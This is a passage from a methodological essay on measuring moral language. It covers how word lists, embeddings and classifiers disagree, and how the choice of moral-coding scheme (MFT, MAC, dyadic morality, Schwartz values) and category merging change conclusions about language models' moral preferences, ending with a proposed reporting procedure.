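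They applied six instruments to English versions of the manifestos, scoring each sentence and averaging the scores for each manifesto. The table also shows how strongly the scores for different foundations correlated within each instrument.

| Instrument | Basis of the score | Correlations between its own foundations |
|---|---|---|
| MFD and MFD 2.0 | Share of words on the list | Close to zero |
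| eMFD | Average weight of the matched words | Mostly 0.3 to 0.5, but negative between virtues and vices |
| DDR | Similarity to a few seed words in a word embedding | Mostly 0.6 to 0.9 |
| CCR | Similarity to questionnaire statements (virtues) and vignettes (vices) | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MoralBERT | Ten trained classifiers, one for each virtue and vice | −0.5 to 0.5 |

With DDR, a manifesto that scores high on care nearly always scores high on authority too, so the instrument hardly separates the foundations. More seriously, Stecker and Hopp found almost no correlation, on average, between different instruments' scores for the same foundation. The clearest exception was the MFD and MFD 2.0, which share some words.

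Manifestos in this collection average almost 1,200 sentences, so random mistakes about single sentences should mostly cancel out. The disagreement is therefore more likely to come from systematic differences between the instruments.

Stecker and Hopp then checked whether this affects a typical research question. Political scientists place parties on a scale that runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditionalist, authoritarian and nationalist. An earlier study had tested whether a party's place on the scale predicts its moral language, and Stecker and Hopp repeated the test with 92 manifestos. They mostly found no relationship when they measured moral language with the eMFD or DDR, but with the MFD they found one for three of the five virtue scores.

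Stecker and Hopp found less fairness language among more traditionalist parties when they counted words from the MFD lists, but more when they used CCR. A researcher who used only one of these instruments could have published a statistically significant result in either direction, depending on which one they used.

Translation added further differences. Stecker and Hopp scored the manifestos in their original languages with translated instruments and compared the results with the English scores. For CCR, the two sets of scores mostly correlated at about 0.6. For the MFD, the correlations ranged from zero to just above 0.5, and the German list did especially badly on authority and sanctity. DDR is harder to assess because Stecker and Hopp's results section puts most of its correlations above 0.6, but their discussion section describes its agreement as the lowest.

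None of this shows which instrument is right. CCR came closest to the human coding of "traditional morality" in the manifestos, but a good match on that one category does not validate a loyalty score. Stecker and Hopp also left out prompted language models because of their cost, opacity and variable output.

They suggest choosing instruments by how well the scores predict outcomes such as persuasion or sharing. That is sensible if the goal is to predict sharing, but a score can do that without measuring the foundation it is named after, as may have happened with the eMFD's sanctity scores.

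### One answer under four schemes

Even a perfect instrument can record only the categories of its scheme. The four main schemes direct a coder's attention to different parts of a text:

| Scheme | What the coder looks for | Categories | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | The moral concern behind a reason | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Property rights, personal freedom |
| MAC | The problem of cooperation behind a reason | Family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness, property | Kindness to strangers and animals, purity |
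| Dyadic morality | Who harms whom | Harm stated, implied, denied or absent, with an agent and a patient | Duties with no named victim |
| Schwartz's values | The aim that the text treats as worth pursuing | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | The line between moral and other aims |

The advice about the brother who steals at work shows how much this matters: "It would be wrong to betray your brother, but the theft hurts his coworkers, and the law asks you to report it." A careful human coder might label its three judgments like this:

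| Judgment | MFT | MAC | Dyadic morality | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betraying the brother is wrong | Loyalty | Family | Implied harm to the brother | Benevolence |
| The theft hurts his coworkers | Care, fairness | Property | Stated harm to the coworkers | Benevolence |
| The law asks for a report | Authority | Deference | No harm | Conformity |

The answer weighs loyalty against care, fairness and authority under MFT, and family against property and deference under MAC. Under Schwartz's scheme, part of the conflict disappears, because the brother and the coworkers are both close to someone involved, and concern for either counts as benevolence. A coder who considers coworkers members of the public could code concern for them as universalism instead, which would restore the conflict.

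Suppose the model gives a hundred answers like this one. Depending on the coding scheme, a researcher could describe the same advice as putting care above loyalty, property above family, or a named injury above an unnamed one. The finding that doesn't depend on the scheme is that the answers contain more reasons for reporting the brother than for protecting him.

### Merging and splitting categories

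A ranking can change even when the coders assign every label the same way. Suppose researchers collect 100 labels from a model's answers:

| Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

If researchers merge equality and proportionality into fairness, fairness ranks first with 46 labels, but if they keep the two separate, as the MFQ-2 does, care ranks first with 30. This changes the main finding from fairness to avoiding harm, although nobody has relabelled any answers.

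Merging also affects the contrast between individualizing and binding foundations. Care and fairness together have 76 labels, but the individualizing total falls to 54 if the researchers count proportionality as a binding foundation, as some others do. Merging doesn't affect comparisons between unchanged categories, so care outnumbers loyalty by three to one under both schemes.

The same choice matters in the Reddit corpus of labelled comments. After Nguyen and colleagues merged its equality and proportionality labels, fairness was the most common foundation, present in 29.5 per cent of comments, ahead of care at 26.5 per cent. Equality or proportionality alone would outrank care only if it occurred in about nine out of ten fairness comments. That is unlikely, so care would probably come first if the labels stayed separate.

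### The same choices under several schemes

A few research teams have kept the models' choices fixed and changed the scheme. In *DailyDilemmas*, GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas and named the values behind each action. In one dilemma, a guest who dislikes a dish that a friend has cooked can eat it, which counts as care, or leave it, which counts as honesty. When a model chose an action, the researchers counted that action's values as selected and the other's as neglected. They then mapped all 301 values onto five frameworks: MFT, the World Values Survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Aristotle's virtues and Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions.

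Some results agreed across frameworks. The models' preference for self-expression over survival fits their neglect of safety among Maslow's needs. But survival includes physical security, so the two results may be the same finding.

Other results would surprise someone who had seen only the MFT scores. The models preferred care to loyalty, yet they neglected friendliness among Aristotle's virtues. Someone who read the preference for care as a general concern with protecting people would also have expected the models to favour safety, but they did not.

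A preference for fairness is not common to all language models. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B, both old models, neglected fairness by 1.9 per cent on average, about 9.5 percentage points below the other models. They also neglected truthfulness by 7.9 per cent, while the others favoured it by 9.4 per cent.

Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, tested MFT and Schwartz's values on the same choices. They used 3,302 dilemmas, each of which becomes more serious over five steps. In one, a person who needs money finds a lost wallet, and later steps add a stranger who claims the wallet, a sick child and a threat of violence. Three language models labelled each of the 33,020 possible actions with one foundation and one Schwartz value. Nine models then chose between the actions.

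Each value's score depends on how often a model chose the action with that label, on a scale from −0.5 (always avoided) to 0.5 (always chosen). Most models ranked the values like this:

| Scheme | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| MFT, including liberty | Care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty |
| Schwartz | Universalism, benevolence, security, self-direction, conformity, tradition, achievement, stimulation, power, hedonism |

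Concern for other people's welfare is at or near the top of both rankings. Care scored between 0.13 and 0.24 for every model at every step. The conclusion that these models favour helping others over personal gain would therefore survive the change of scheme.

Two other conclusions would not survive a change of scheme. Loyalty comes last under MFT, which suggests that the models give little weight to personal ties. But benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to us, comes second under Schwartz's scheme. Helping a friend can count as care under MFT and as benevolence under Schwartz's scheme, so a low loyalty score does not mean that the models give little weight to friendship.

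Authority also ranks above liberty under MFT, which suggests that the models prefer obedience to freedom. But self-direction ranks above conformity and tradition under Schwartz's scheme, which suggests the reverse. The MFT evidence is weak in any case, because the models chose authority over liberty in only 53 per cent of direct comparisons.

The labelling rules may have affected these results. Wu and colleagues required the two actions in a dilemma to have different labels, even when both served the same value. In one published example, two of the three labelling models chose care for an action, but its final label is liberty, possibly because the other action already had the care label. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus, which helped label the actions, were also among the nine models that chose between them.

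Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack stable moral principles, partly because some of the models' preferences seem circular. This conclusion has weaker support under MFT than under the other scheme. In their MFT example, models prefer care to sanctity and sanctity to fairness, but are nearly indifferent between care and fairness. These preferences aren't circular, because the models still favour care over fairness in 52 to 54 per cent of cases.

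Under Schwartz's scheme, three models' preferences formed a circle: self-direction ranked above conformity, conformity above stimulation, and stimulation above self-direction. But each comparison comes from different dilemmas, so differences in content could produce the circle without any change in the models' principles.

Comparing separate studies is riskier because the dilemmas change along with the scheme. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen and colleagues used Reddit dilemmas and found that "benevolence and connection" had the lowest winning rate against other values in all three models. This seems to contradict the high rank of benevolence in *The Staircase of Ethics*.

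The contradiction may come partly from how the categories are named. Chen and colleagues' category includes "perseverance in love", which their clustering places under loyalty in relationships and then under commitment. An MFT coder would probably call that loyalty, which also came last in *The Staircase of Ethics*. The dilemmas also differ. A person who asks Reddit whether to leave a small town for a city has already raised the possibility of personal growth, which is absent from a dilemma about a lost wallet. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to label the Reddit options with MFT and Schwartz's values and recalculate the winning rates.

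### Published mappings and overlapping categories

A mapping shows which labels the same text receives under different schemes. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* includes one for its 140 moral statements, which 35 people and 12 models put in order of priority. The table paraphrases some of them:

| Statement | Schwartz | MFT | MAC label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who contribute more deserve a larger share | Achievement | Fairness | Reciprocity |
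| Unequal pay for the same work is unjust | Universalism | Fairness | Resources |
| Rules should apply equally, whatever a person's status | Universalism | Fairness | Coordination |
| Cruel, humiliating jokes are wrong | Benevolence | Care | Reciprocity |
| Taking a risk to protect a stranger is admirable | Universalism | Care | Heroism |
| Failing to comfort a close friend in distress is a serious moral failure | Benevolence | Care | Kinship |
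| Standing by friends under unfair attack is admirable | Benevolence | Loyalty, care | Reciprocity |

The statements about contributions and equal pay have the same MFT label, but their Schwartz values are on opposite sides of the circle. A model could rank one near the top and the other near the bottom and still get a middling fairness score.

The mapping also contains debatable choices. The researchers used 17 MAC labels instead of the theory's seven. Some of the added labels, such as "autonomy" and "environment", are not types of cooperation in Curry's theory. They labelled one statement about a friend as kinship and another as reciprocity, whereas Curry places friendship under group. Because the researchers published the labels, readers can see these decisions and change them.

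The study's regional comparison of models with people uses only Schwartz's scheme. Regrouping the same rankings by MFT and MAC labels would show whether models differ from people in the same places under all three schemes. This comparison should use average ranks rather than counts of top-ranked statements, because 75 of the 140 statements have a fairness label and only 13 have a purity label.

Overlap between categories is not limited to statements that researchers write for models. In *MoVa*, Chen and colleagues used their prompt to label the items in three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The model always found the category that an item was meant to measure, but it often found others too:

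| Questionnaire | Items with more than one category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MFQ | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| MAC questionnaire | 12 of 42 | 29% |
| Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire | 17 of 40 | 43% |

One MFQ item concerns whether fair treatment should guide the government when it makes laws. The model labelled it both fairness and authority. Chen and colleagues reworded the item to refer to society instead of government and laws, which left only the fairness label. A Schwartz item about curiosity counted as stimulation as well as self-direction.

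Chen and colleagues suggest that separate items become harder to write as the number of categories grows. Neighbouring Schwartz values also overlap by design, so the high figure for that questionnaire is not necessarily a fault. The labels come from one prompted model, and they show which topics an item mentions, not how people answer it. Even so, they are a reason for caution about coding schemes that allow only one label per text, because the more categories overlap, the more a ranking depends on how coders break ties.

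### Rereading the preference for care and fairness

The most common conclusion about models' moral outlook is that they favour care and fairness. Both Kirgis's comparison with American ratings and *The Staircase of Ethics* support this conclusion, though the two older models in *DailyDilemmas* are partial exceptions. The readings below are inferences from the schemes' definitions, not findings.

MFT associates relatively high concern for care and fairness with American liberals, so the pattern looks like a political lean. Under dyadic morality, the models may simply be responding to harm that a text makes explicit. Cruelty and cheating usually have an obvious victim, while an employee's joke about his company's bad year does not. But Kirgis found a gap between models and people who had read the same scenarios. The harm reading can explain that gap only with a further assumption, such as that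 people imagine victims where models do not.

MAC separates behaviours that MFT groups under care and fairness, such as comforting relatives, returning favours, protecting strangers, dividing things equally and respecting property. A model might put great weight on returning favours and little on equal division, and still get a high MFT fairness score.

Researchers could test the political reading against the harm reading with scenarios that vary the foundation and the victim separately. Here is an invented example of each combination:

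| | Victim and damage named | Neither named |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A footballer tells the other team about a teammate's injured knee, and they kick it. | A footballer wears a rival team's shirt on holiday. |
| Fairness | An employer pays a cleaner half of what he owes her, and she can't afford food. | A student copies an answer in a practice test that nobody marks. |

People and models would rate how wrong each act is on the same scale, and researchers would subtract the human average from the model's rating. If the difference is −0.5 for both loyalty scenarios and +0.3 for both fairness scenarios, the foundation explains the pattern. If it is +0.3 for both scenarios with a named victim and −0.5 for both without one, explicit harm explains it.

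A real test would need dozens of scenarios of each kind, matched for severity. People would also need to rate how harmful each act seems, since some will see a victim even in the practice test. Researchers should report these ratings separately for liberals and conservatives. If liberals are as sensitive to named victims as the models are, both readings could be true.

To test the MAC reading, coders who haven't seen the foundation labels could label the same scenarios with MAC's seven types of cooperation. If models rate broken promises more severely than people do, but not unequal division, then the conclusion that models favour fairness is too broad.

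### A procedure for reporting

A researcher should choose the main scheme before looking at any results, and write down the categories, whether fairness is kept as one category or split, the rules for texts that fit several categories, and the comparison that will decide the question. Six instruments and two ways of treating fairness already give 12 possible analyses. If there were no real effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be about 46 per cent. Analyses of the same texts are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5 per cent.

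Before changing the scheme, the researcher should run a second instrument for the same categories. If a word list and a classifier disagree about loyalty, the researcher can settle which is right by having people code a sample, but not by running a MAC analysis.

The second scheme should come from a different theory, because dividing one foundation into two categories tests only that division. Coders must apply both schemes to exactly the same answers, since new answers bring in other differences. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, rewording the prompt changed GPT-5.1's ranking of the statements so much that the average rankings correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3. Ideally, different people apply the second scheme without seeing the first set of labels. A language model that applies both schemes can make the same mistake in both.

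The researcher then publishes the mapping as a table of how often each pair of labels occurred together. Of the 46 fairness labels in the invented count, perhaps 20 are also fairness under MAC, 14 are reciprocity, 8 are property and 4 fit none of the seven types. Readers can see that most of the fairness labels were about something other than dividing things up. Texts that fit no category belong in the table too, because dropping them would make the schemes appear to agree more than they do.

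Finally, the researcher claims only what both schemes support. Suppose that model A appeals to loyalty in 120 of 1,000 answers and model B in 80. Under MAC, 65 of A's 120 answers are about family and 55 are about groups, while B has 25 about family and 55 about groups. The models differ only in the family answers. The paper can report that A appeals to family ties more often than B does, but not that it appeals more often to loyalty to teams, employers or countries.
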